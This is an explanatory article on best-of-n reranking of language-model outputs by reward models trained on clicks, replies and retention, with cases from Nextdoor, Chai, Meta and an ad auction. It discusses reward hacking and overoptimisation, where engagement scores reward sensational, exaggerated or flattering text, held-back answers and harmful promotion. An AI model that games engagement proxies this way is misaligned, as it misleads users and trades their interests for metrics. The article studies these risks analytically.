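# Reranking language model outputs for business metrics and its effect on text quality

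## What is reward-based reranking, and what is it asked to improve?

Reward-based reranking chooses among several texts that a language model has written for the same purpose. A second model scores each text, and the system uses the one with the highest score. Companies use this method for email subject lines, push notifications, marketing emails and chatbot replies. The score usually represents the chance that a user will click, reply or come back, and it may have little to do with whether the text is accurate or useful.

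Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails its users posts that might interest them. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2023) describes an experiment on the subject lines of these emails. ChatGPT was the *generator*, the language model that writes the texts, and it wrote five subject lines, or *candidates*, for the same post. Another model, the *reward model*, gave each candidate a *score* for how likely it was to attract clicks, and Nextdoor sent the candidate with the highest score. This method is called *best-of-n selection*, where n is the number of candidates, in this case five. Many papers call it "rejection sampling".

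*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure in a few lines of code. It draws n candidates independently from the generator, scores each one with a reward model, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The generator itself does not change. The company pays to generate n texts and shows one, and the quality of the choice depends entirely on the reward model.

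### How a reward model learns to predict clicks

A *pointwise* reward model takes in one text and estimates whether it will succeed. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built such models for Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Users' behaviour supplied the labels, so no paid annotators were needed. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging only if the user wrote back. Other versions used requests for a different reply, or the star ratings that some users left. The trained model estimates the probability that a reply is engaging, given the conversation so far. In early tests, the app generated four replies and showed the user the one with the highest estimate.

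Such labels are easy to collect, but clicks depend on more than the wording. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PushGen*, tried pointwise training for push notifications at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, but abandoned it. The creator's popularity, the quality of the video and the make-up of the audience all affected the click-through rate (the share of people shown a text who click on it), so a dull notification about a famous creator could look like good writing. Old logs of headlines and clicks have a similar problem. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) gives the example of time trends, which can influence both what a firm writes and how users respond.

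A *pairwise* reward model learns from comparisons, which hold most of these other causes fixed. Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which one had the higher click-through rate. The reward model it adopted picked the winner in 73.6% of test pairs. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) at Meta likewise trained only on comparisons within a single A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the outcomes. Open rates from different campaigns are hard to compare because audience, season and placement all affect them.

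Pointwise models can outperform pairwise ones. Nextdoor trained both kinds on about 50,000 examples from the same A/B tests, each of which compared two subject lines for the same post. The best pointwise model picked the better subject line 66.9% of the time, and the best pairwise model 65.0%. The source of the labels seems to matter more than whether the model takes one text or two as input. Both models were still wrong about a third of the time, on a task where guessing is right half the time.

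The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If candidate A has score a and candidate B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose one subject line scores 1.1 and another 0.8. The gap is 0.3, and e^(−0.3) is about 0.74, so the first line's predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.74), or 57%. Equal scores give 50%, and a 90% chance requires a gap of about 2.2. The forecast depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.1 and 100.8 would also give 57%, and a single score is meaningless on its own. A gap of 0.3 is realistic. When Lee and colleagues gave their generator a ranking of its first batch of texts and asked for a second batch, the average score rose by about that much.

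Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average penalty over all the pairs in the data. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual winner. In the example above, the penalty is 0.55 if the first line won and 0.85 if it lost.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the formula's assumptions as often violated in practice. The formula gives each text one number, so it cannot represent a text that is better in one respect and worse in another. It also assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C) and that comparisons are independent. For a company, the single-number assumption probably matters most. A subject line that older residents open and students ignore gets one score for both groups, and Nextdoor sent each post about 600 times without personalising the subject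 line.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) discuss a further difficulty in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The original formula suits players who meet many times, as in one public ranking of chatbots, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A text in a reward model's training data typically appears in one comparison, and the candidates it must score later appear in none, so the model has to infer a score from features of the text. However, selecting a text requires less information than the formula provides. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model only has to put the texts in the right order, and they show that an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can serve as an alternative.

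### From judgements of quality to business metrics

Language-model researchers first used best-of-n selection to improve quality as people judged it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, but they also drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the top scorer. This tested their reward models against ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner and at a lower level of quality. A year later, selection was the main method in *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 search the web and answer questions, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the best of 64 to an unselected answer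 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning on the same reward model. Zeng and colleagues cite WebGPT as the source of their method.

Stiennon and colleagues hoped that learning from human preferences would replace simple metrics that only roughly match what designers want. Their example of the problem was YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. Companies that rerank for engagement use the same method but train the reward model on clicks, the kind of metric the method was meant to replace.

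Clicks and email opens are the most common *business metrics*, the measured outcomes a company wants to raise. Chatbot companies also count conversation length, which Irvine and colleagues define as the average number of user messages per session, and retention, the share of users who are active on a given day (often the thirtieth) after their first conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies will get a "love" reaction. Many firms care most about sales, but purchase data are noisier than engagement data and arrive later, so Lee and colleagues measured only engagement. Retention is also slow to measure, because a thirty-day figure takes at least thirty days, during which the test group has to keep the same chatbot. Companies therefore often train on a quicker substitute for the metric they want to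 raise, as Chai did when it trained on whether the user wrote back.

None of these metrics records what the text is worth to its readers, including its accuracy and helpfulness, whether or not anyone measures it. That is *true quality*, and several parts of it can suffer:

- **Accuracy.** Meta's "love" model gave high scores to warm farewells and was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.
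- **Helpfulness.** A reply that holds back the useful part can keep a conversation going longer than one that answers the question.
- **Tone and variety.** *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that a generator fine-tuned on A/B-tested headlines put the word "shocking" in 43.7% of its headlines, up from 0.7%, and used a narrower vocabulary.
- **Safety.** El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win engagement on a simulated social network. Engagement rose by 7.5% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

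The headline and social-network results come from training the generator, so they don't measure the effect of reranking alone, but they indicate which text properties to monitor.

### From score to metric to true quality

Khalaf and colleagues, like most researchers on the subject, distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score, from the true reward, which is what the designer wants. In a commercial product, the business metric is a third quantity between the two. The company selects outputs by score because it expects the score to predict the metric, and it wants to raise the metric partly because it expects satisfied readers to click, reply and return. Either expectation can be wrong even when the other is right.

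The first link failed in Meta's experiment. Lee and colleagues tested 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by a language model, on 5.1 million recipients. The highest-scoring email ranked 43rd in open rate, below the average email written by a person, and the most-opened email ranked 19th by score. This was a hard test because the machine-written emails had already passed earlier rounds of ranking and a human review, which would have removed many of the obviously weak ones. The scores were still useful for drawing up a shortlist, but not for picking the single best email.

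The best account of the second link is theoretical. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that aims to make its users better off but observes only their behaviour, while the users often choose in the moment what they would not choose on reflection. In the model, some users get very little from long sessions, and some changes to the platform raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy. The model covers media platforms in general and the paper has no measurements of generated text, so it shows that the link can fail but not how often it does.

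An A/B test on clicks will reveal when the score stops predicting clicks, and more or fresher data may fix the problem. But if clicks stop tracking quality, the same test will still show an improvement. For example, a subject line that exaggerates what a post contains will get more opens, and a better click predictor will find such lines more reliably. A company therefore has to measure quality separately, by checking facts, asking readers or tracking how many of them leave.

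Selection can also weaken the link between score and quality, because a score may predict quality poorly among the extreme candidates that selection favours, even if it predicts quality fairly well among ordinary ones. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

### Three uses of the same reward

Reranking is one of three ways a company can use a trained reward model. The reward model chooses which of the generator's outputs to serve, and the generator itself doesn't change. Every text a user sees is therefore one the generator would sometimes have written without the reward model, and switching the reward model off immediately restores the old behaviour.

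Reranking can also be used to select training data. The generator writes many candidates, and the company fine-tunes it on the ones that score highest. *BrowserAgent* (2025) calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning and describes it as a widely adopted strategy. The shared name causes confusion because this method and best-of-n serving use the same selection step, but this method changes the generator. The reward model's preferences then affect every text the generator later writes, including text that is never scored. Repeated rounds can compound the effect.

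The third use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator directly so that its texts earn higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues lowered the score as the generator moved away from its starting point, partly to keep it from writing texts unlike any the reward model was trained on. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as the standard way to fit language models to human preferences.

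Real systems mix these uses. Meta's system, for example, fed the reward model's ranking back into the generator's prompt to get better candidates, without retraining anything, and used a live experiment to make the final choice. The distinction matters most when interpreting the evidence, because much of what researchers know about the side effects of optimizing for clicks, reactions or sales comes from generators trained on the reward. Reranking with the same reward model has the same blind spots, but it can only pick from what an unchanged generator writes, so a figure such as the 43.7% for "shocking" is not an estimate of what a best-of-5 system would send.

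## How does picking the best of n candidates change the text?

Best-of-n selection changes only how often readers see each text the generator can write. A few short rules describe the change, and most of them depend only on n, not on what the reward model prefers.

### Where the winner comes from

The *reference distribution* is the probability that the generator writes each possible text for a given request, before any selection. A text's percentile, u, is the share of texts drawn from this distribution that score lower. A text at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the generator would write.

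A single random candidate is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n lands below u only if all n candidates do, and the chance of that is u^n. The winner's density is the rate at which u^n grows as u rises:

density at percentile u = n·u^(n−1)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from this formula, which assumes that no two texts score the same. A density of 1 means that texts at that percentile are as common after selection as before. With Nextdoor's five subject lines, the density is 5 at the top, 0.31 at the median and under 0.01 at the 20th percentile. Texts above about the 67th percentile become more common, and all others become rarer.

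On average, the best of n candidates scores at percentile n/(n+1), which is the 83rd for five candidates. The same fraction is the chance that the winner outscores one new, unselected text. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that if n candidates go through selection and one more does not, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the n with probability n/(n+1). Ties can only lower this probability.

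In WebGPT, the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 64 should outscore an unselected answer about 98% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from ordinary disagreement among readers, and the rest comes from the reward model giving higher scores to answers that people did not find better.

Picking the best of n candidates can make a text, or a class of texts, at most n times as likely as before, because a text can win only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing it once. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, fine-tuning raised the share of headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Picking the best of five from the original generator could have raised it to at most 3.5%, even if the reward model always ranked headlines with that word first. Reaching 43.7% would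 have taken at least 82 candidates per headline. The limit loosens as n grows. A flaw that appears in 2% of candidates can appear in at most 10% of winners when n is 5, but in up to 87% when n is 100.

### How far selection moves the text

Researchers usually express the overall change as a *KL divergence*. For each text that the system sends after selection, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average over all the texts sent. The unit is the nat, and zero means no change. For best-of-n selection the ratio inside the logarithm is n·u^(n−1), and the average comes to

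KL divergence = log n − (n−1)/n

The first term alone would be the answer if every winner came from the very top of the range. Most winners fall slightly below that, so the second term subtracts just under one nat.

| Candidates (n) | Average percentile of the winner | Average score gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80th | 1.03 | 0.64 |
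| 16 | 94th | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.51 | 3.62 |

The score gains are calculated for normally distributed scores. Going from one candidate to four adds 1.03 standard deviations, the next twelve candidates add 0.74, and the next 84 add another 0.74. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) proves that, whatever the distribution of scores, an extra candidate never adds more to the expected maximum than the one before it. The text also keeps drifting, by 0.64 nats in the first step in the table, another 1.20 in the second and another 1.78 in the third, so each further gain in score takes more drift as well as more computation. The four candidates in Chai's early tests and Nextdoor's five are at the low end of this range, where gains take the least of both.

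Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is exact in the idealised case where candidates never repeat and never tie. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely replies. Selection can at most return the better reply every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

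The formula is nearly right for long texts, because the generator almost never writes the same thing twice. If no text has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For five candidates, that is at most 0.004 nats when the most likely text has a probability of one in ten thousand. But Beirami and colleagues also tested prompts with little room for variation, such as a request for the capital of France, and the formula clearly overstated the divergence at around 20 candidates. Subject lines and push notifications probably fall in between, and a company can check by counting how often its generator produces duplicates.

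KL divergence measures how far the text has moved but not in which direction. The formula depends on n, not the reward model, so selecting for accuracy and selecting for exaggeration both give 0.81 nats at n = 5. KL divergence can also fail to reflect changes that readers would notice. In experiments, Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that did not show up in the estimated divergence.

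The ratio n·u^(n−1) depends only on a text's rank, so a company can estimate it without knowing the generator's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to forecast the results of best-of-n from old logs of texts and their outcomes, such as clicks. For each logged text, which was sent without selection, the company generates fresh candidates for the same request and estimates the text's rank from the share that score lower. It then weights the text's outcome by the ratio. For best-of-5, a text at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.3 and one at the median gets 0.31. The company can make this forecast for any n, which helps it choose n. The forecast gets noisier as n rises because it depends more on high-scoring texts, which are rare in the logs. The paper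 tests the method on synthetic data and school mathematics problems, not on clicks.

### Softer selection

Plain best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate even when its lead is tiny. This relies heavily on the reward model's accuracy, and Nextdoor's model picked the wrong subject line a third of the time. Softer selection rules choose partly at random.

They all approximate the *exponentially tilted distribution*, which gives the highest possible average score for a given amount of KL divergence. It multiplies each text's original probability by e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At T = 0.3, if one text scores 0.3 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. No practical system can sample from this distribution directly because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain,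 choosing even the next word correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an approximation that needs only a handful of candidates:

1. Draw n candidates and score them, as before.
2. Compute e^(score/T) for each candidate.
3. Pick one candidate at random, with chances proportional to these numbers.

If three subject lines score 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2, soft best-of-n picks the top one 95% of the time at T = 0.1. The chances are about 71%, 26% and 3.5% at T = 0.3, and 47%, 34% and 19% at T = 1. As T approaches zero, the method becomes plain best-of-n, and as T grows, it approaches a random pick, which is the same as no selection. (Khalaf and colleagues define the setting inversely, so a large value means strict selection.) With two candidates and T = 1, soft best-of-n picks each text with the win probability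 given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

Doubling every score doesn't change which candidate plain best-of-n picks, a property that Sriraman and Block (2026) call scale invariance in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In soft best-of-n, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a company that retrains its reward model may have to set the temperature again.

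The gap between the approximation and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it is much larger at low temperatures. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a gap of at most about 0.05 nats with five candidates at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 100,000 candidates.

Whether plain best-of-n makes good use of its drift depends on how the gain is measured. In an example with three possible texts, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows it falling well short of the best attainable average score until n reaches about 50. Gui and colleagues instead calculate the highest possible chance of outscoring an unselected text at each level of KL divergence, and best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it for every n. The results differ because average score depends on how far apart the texts' scores are, while the chance of winning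 depends only on their order. Average score is the better guide when the score has a direct meaning, as with a predicted click probability. A Bradley-Terry score measures only how likely a text is to win a comparison, so Gui and colleagues' more favourable result applies.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, *Best-of-Poisson*, partly as a hedge against the loss of true quality that heavy selection can bring. The system first draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and then runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. The winner's density at percentile u becomes

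(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1))

and, when scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution with the same average score. The saving over plain best-of-n is small. With μ = 4, which means five candidates on average, the winner sits at the 81st percentile on average and the divergence is 0.67 nats. Plain best-of-n would need about 0.69 nats to reach the same percentile. The main attraction is finer control. Moving from one candidate to two lifts the average percentile from 50 to 67 in a single jump, whereas μ can take any value in between.

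### Changing n from one request to the next

Raman and colleagues point out in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) that a fixed n wastes computation, because some requests produce a strong candidate after a few draws and others need many. They give an example of two requests, one for which 95% of candidates are good and one for which only 5% are. If each request gets 25 candidates, an average of 1.72 of the two requests end up with a good text. If each gets ten and the remaining thirty go to whichever request still has no good candidate, the average rises to 1.87 with the same total of fifty.

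Their general method works in the same two stages. In the first, it draws a few candidates for every request in a batch, fits a smooth curve to each request's scores, and uses the curve to estimate how much each further candidate would raise the maximum score. In the second, it allocates the remaining budget one candidate at a time to the request with the largest expected increase. Across 12 combinations of generator and reward model, Raman and colleagues found it competitive with fixed budgets 20% larger, but they designed it for large budgets per request. A company that draws only four or five candidates per request would have little left to allocate after the first stage.

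Other methods decide after each candidate whether to draw another. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the score distribution each time and stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies drawing another, so it stops early when the scores are similar. Beirami and colleagues analyze a simpler rule that keeps drawing until a candidate passes a fixed score. If one text in five passes, the rule needs five candidates on average and its winner sits at the 90th percentile on average, compared with the 83rd for best-of-5. But its KL divergence is 1.61 nats, twice that of best-of-5, and best-of-9 would reach the 90th percentile with 1.31. The threshold rule therefore scores higher than best-of-n for the same average computation but lower for the same KL divergence.

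Drawing candidates one after another also makes the user wait longer. The two-stage method needs only two rounds of generation, and it can generate the candidates within each round in parallel.

### Steering the text word by word

Ranking can begin only when the candidates are complete, but other methods use a second model to steer the generator as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a second model to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have some property, such as formality. At each step, their system multiplies the generator's probability for each next token by the predicted chance of the property if that token comes next. It then rescales the products to add up to one and draws the next token from the resulting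 distribution.

Suppose a generator gives "update" a 60% chance of being the next word and "warning" a 10% chance. A second model predicts that users will click on 3% of subject lines that continue with "update" and 9% of those that continue with "warning". Multiplying each word's chance by its predicted click rate gives 1.8% and 0.9%, so "update" drops from six times as likely as "warning" to twice as likely. The second model could be trained on a log of subject lines and clicks, since each finished line supplies one example for every point at which it could be cut off.

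Predicting the finished text, not just the next word, lets the system prepare for what comes later. In one test, it completed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence. To rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would fall on the tenth syllable. It met all three conditions for 44% of the couplets, while the unguided generator, GPT-2 Medium, never did. The writing got worse, with an automatic grammar score falling from 0.52 to 0.44, and Yang and Klein attribute this decline to the difficulty of the constraint. To save time, their system considers only the 200 most likely next words at each step. It also needs the generator's word probabilities, which ranking finished texts does not require.

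Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea from yes-or-no properties to any score. Their second model estimates the score a text would get on average if the generator finished it unaided. The system can use this estimate to reweight single words, much as FUDGE does, or to choose between blocks. In the block version, the generator writes K short continuations and the system keeps the one with the highest estimate, repeating until the text ends. This version reached the same scores as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. It also lets the reader start on the first block while the system works on the next. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) also found, on 1,024 prompts, that choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 finished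 texts.

However, block selection loses the tight limit on drift. Each choice can make a continuation up to K times as likely, and the factors multiply. A 256-token reply contains 16 blocks of 16 tokens, so with K = 4, a text can become up to 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) times as likely, rather than 4 times. The upper bound on KL divergence rises from 0.64 nats to about 10. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because models show significant signs of overfitting beyond that point. Actual drift may be far below these bounds, but a company that chose reranking to stay close to its generator can no longer rely on the formula to guarantee it. The second model must also score a text before it is complete, when the claims that would make it false or useful may still be missing.

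### One reply, several advertisers

So far, a single company has set the score, but a chatbot's reply can also promote several firms at once, each of which would pay to influence it. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents an auction for this case, called MOSAIC. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate reply. The system adds up the values for each candidate and picks one by a version of soft best-of-n. The goal is a high total value for the advertisers after subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from a chatbot with no advertising instructions. The temperature sets the size of the penalty.

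In one example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and two fictional firms want to be mentioned. MusicMastery offers lessons, and InstaTune sells instruments and learning aids. The ordinary chatbot almost never names such brands, and selection can raise that tiny probability only by a modest factor. The auction therefore takes its candidates from a second version of the chatbot, whose prompt contains a one-line description of each advertiser. To correct for the switch, it weights each candidate by the ratio of its probability under the ordinary chatbot to its probability under the prompted one. With this change, four candidates came closer to the ideal distribution than 20 from the ordinary chatbot. The selected reply recommended both firms and said that InstaTune offers apps, software and games, which its description did not mention.

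Advertisers might exaggerate their values to influence the choice, so the auction also sets payments that make honest reporting each advertiser's best strategy. An advertiser's average payment is the temperature multiplied by the KL divergence between the selection probabilities with and without its report, so it pays more the further its report shifts those probabilities. An advertiser that is indifferent between all the candidates pays nothing.

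Users don't bid in this auction, so their only protection is the penalty for straying from the ordinary chatbot's replies, which treats similarity to those replies as a proxy for usefulness. Soumalias and colleagues tested the design on 50 questions with two simulated advertisers each. The results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how real users would react to such replies.

### The cost in computation and variety

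*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the choice of n as a basic tradeoff between reward and computation. Most of the computation goes into writing the candidates, because a language model runs once for every token it writes, while a reward model can read a finished text in a single run. With 20 candidates of 100 tokens each, writing takes 2,000 runs and scoring takes 20. Standard optimisations reduce the computation, and MOSAIC needed about as much computing time for its 20 candidates as for five ordinary queries. Candidates can also run in parallel, so the user's wait need not grow in proportion to n.

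How much the extra computation matters depends heavily on the product. Nextdoor sent about 600 emails for each post, so generating five candidates added little computation per email. A chatbot has to generate all n candidates at every turn of every conversation. Gui and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning a generator to imitate the winners of best-of-n, so that it generates only one output per response, but the n-fold limit is then no longer guaranteed.

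Selection also makes the texts that different users see more alike. Half of all winners come from the top 13% of the reference distribution when n is 5, from the top 4% when n is 16, and from the top 0.7% when n is 100. If the high scorers share a style, that style becomes more common among the winners. Suppose a fifth of candidates are phrased as questions and the reward model always ranks questions first. Best-of-5 then picks a question 67% of the time, and best-of-16 picks one 97% of the time. A reward model that predicts clicks for the average user will make texts more alike in this way even if a large minority prefers something else.

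In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with advertising headlines at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content-sharing platform. They write that systems built for headline quality and clicks often produce generic headlines that fail to appeal to different audiences. They trained a generator, called DIVER, to write several different headlines at once, using reinforcement learning rather than reranking. The reward averages five parts, including diversity, faithfulness to the advertisement and predicted click-through rate. When they removed the diversity part, the headlines covered 49% of 16 predefined styles, down from 63%, and faithfulness hardly changed.

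However, these results don't show that rewarding clicks makes the text less varied. Removing the click part of the reward also reduced the range of styles, to 47%, and the paper includes no version trained on clicks alone. In live use, the full system raised click-through rate by 1.4% and advertiser value by 4.0%, so variety and clicks rose together on this platform. Variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the styles that count towards DIVER's diversity reward include exaggeration.

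## Does reranking raise clicks and retention in live products?

Companies that have published live tests of reranking mostly report gains, from 1% more sessions at Nextdoor to 30% better retention at Chai. But companies rarely publish failed tests. Several of these companies also changed the generator when they added reranking, so it is often unclear how much of the gain came from reranking itself.

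### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor used the first few words of a post as the subject line of the email about it. When Zeng and colleagues replaced these with lines written by ChatGPT, sessions fell by 6.5%. For a post that began with a sentence about a petition in Papillion, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This line was more informative than the original, but it read like marketing, and its click-through rate was only 56% of the original's. Telling ChatGPT to copy the most interesting phrase from the post word for word reduced the loss in sessions to 2.8%.

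Nextdoor got the labels for its reward model from A/B tests that compared two kinds of subject line, the post's opening words and a line written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's line won if its click-through rate was more than 10% above the other's, and lost if it was more than 10% below. Nextdoor dropped posts where the difference was 10% or less, along with posts it had sent fewer than 300 times. ChatGPT's line won in 40% of the roughly 50,000 remaining examples.

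The reward model was the smallest version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on these examples. A larger version was no more accurate. A version of ChatGPT with no training on clicks, asked to choose the more engaging line, picked the winner 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The trained reward model was 66.85% accurate, compared with about 60% for always choosing the post's opening words. It was useful because it could identify some of the pairs in which ChatGPT's line was better, though it missed 63% of them. Its published error rates imply that it chose ChatGPT's line in only about 22% of test pairs and was right in 67% of those.

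In the live test, choosing between the two lines raised sessions by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%, compared with always using the opening words. The same ChatGPT prompt without the reward model had lowered sessions by 2.8%, so selection made a difference of nearly four percentage points. This is good evidence for selection because the generator was the same in both cases, although part of the benefit must come from being able to fall back on the opening words. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

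The test with five ChatGPT candidates was a separate, less successful experiment. Offline, the average score was 18% higher with two candidates than with one, 29% higher with three and 42% with five. Online, Nextdoor compared one, three and five candidates and found no further gain over the simpler choice between ChatGPT's line and the opening words. Zeng and colleagues suggest that random noise may have hidden an improvement. Nextdoor normally stores ChatGPT's output for each post and shares it between test groups, but it had not set this up for this experiment.

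The reward model may also have been poorly suited to the task. It was trained only on comparisons between a ChatGPT line and the opening of a post, but best-of-five required it to choose among ChatGPT lines. Zeng and colleagues found that it made mistakes when two lines were very similar. For example, it wrongly preferred "Keep your cars locked at all times" to nearly the same line starting with "Please". Five phrases copied from one short post will often be about as similar as those two lines.

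Nextdoor also fine-tuned a generator on the winning lines. The fine-tuned model's output scored at least as high as the post's opening words 84% of the time, but 72% of those lines were identical to the opening words, so the company kept using ChatGPT.

Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a guardrail against spam-like subject lines and misleading ones that look like clickbait. They did not test this. They report clicks, sessions, active users and revenue, but no fact checks, reader ratings or complaints. The training also gives little reason to expect such protection, because the labels record only which line got more clicks.

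The instruction to copy phrases exactly probably does more to keep the lines accurate, since it should stop ChatGPT from inventing events. But under the same prompt, ChatGPT must also write a line that "brings curiosity" and cut long phrases before the last part, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ..." One pair that the reward model judged correctly consisted of the post's opening words, "Good morning neighbors.", and ChatGPT's line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car. ChatGPT's line gives readers more information about the post but is also more sensational, and click data cannot show which of these qualities attracted them.

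### Chai's companion chatbots

Chai ran the most direct tests of reranking, comparing the same chatbot with and without a reward model. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. The reward models' training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply.

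The first test compared average conversation length between groups over twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. Any reward model that beat the previous best then went into a thirty-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

With four candidates per reply, a reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations about 50% longer. Ten times as much training data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain, whereas making the reward model ten times larger added only 5.0. In another test, switching to a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J lengthened conversations by about 17%, while adding the reward model lengthened them by about 37%. The two effects were roughly additive, so the reward model worked about as well with either version.

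Chai also ran a thirty-day test of three reward models that differed only in what they predicted. All the changes in the table are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
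| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model trained on continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on retention are about ±4.5 percentage points, so the combined label may not be better than the label based on requests for another reply. Both did much better than continuation alone. These gains are relative, and Chai does not publish the underlying rates. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% gain would mean that 13% stayed.

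These results undermine Chai's testing procedure. The model that predicted requests for another reply barely lengthened conversations, so the first stage would normally have rejected it, even though its retention gain was twice that of the continuation model. The paper's abstract says that an increase in conversation length of up to 70% translates into a retention gain of more than 30%, but the model with the 30.3% retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

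One possible explanation is that asking for a different reply is a much clearer sign of disappointment than writing back, which people do for many reasons, including confusion. Irvine and colleagues did not test this.

The star ratings suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error, while models trained to predict at least two stars and at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%. Much of the benefit at Nextdoor also seems to come from rejecting weak candidates.

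Irvine and colleagues did not measure any properties of the text itself, such as whether the selected replies were more repetitive, more flattering or less safe. Their closest measure of quality is a fall of about 8% in requests for another reply, which suggests that users were more satisfied with the replies at the time. The paper also appears unfinished, since it still has placeholders for some numbers, including the margin of error for its largest test of n.

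### More candidates and longer waits

Raising the number of candidates from four to eight made Chai's conversations 6.9% longer, and raising it to sixteen made them 13.6% longer. Chai stayed with four because each doubling also doubled the cost of generating replies, and users dislike waiting. Deliberately delaying replies by one second made conversations 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. If going from four candidates to eight added two seconds to the wait, the delay would cancel most of the benefit.

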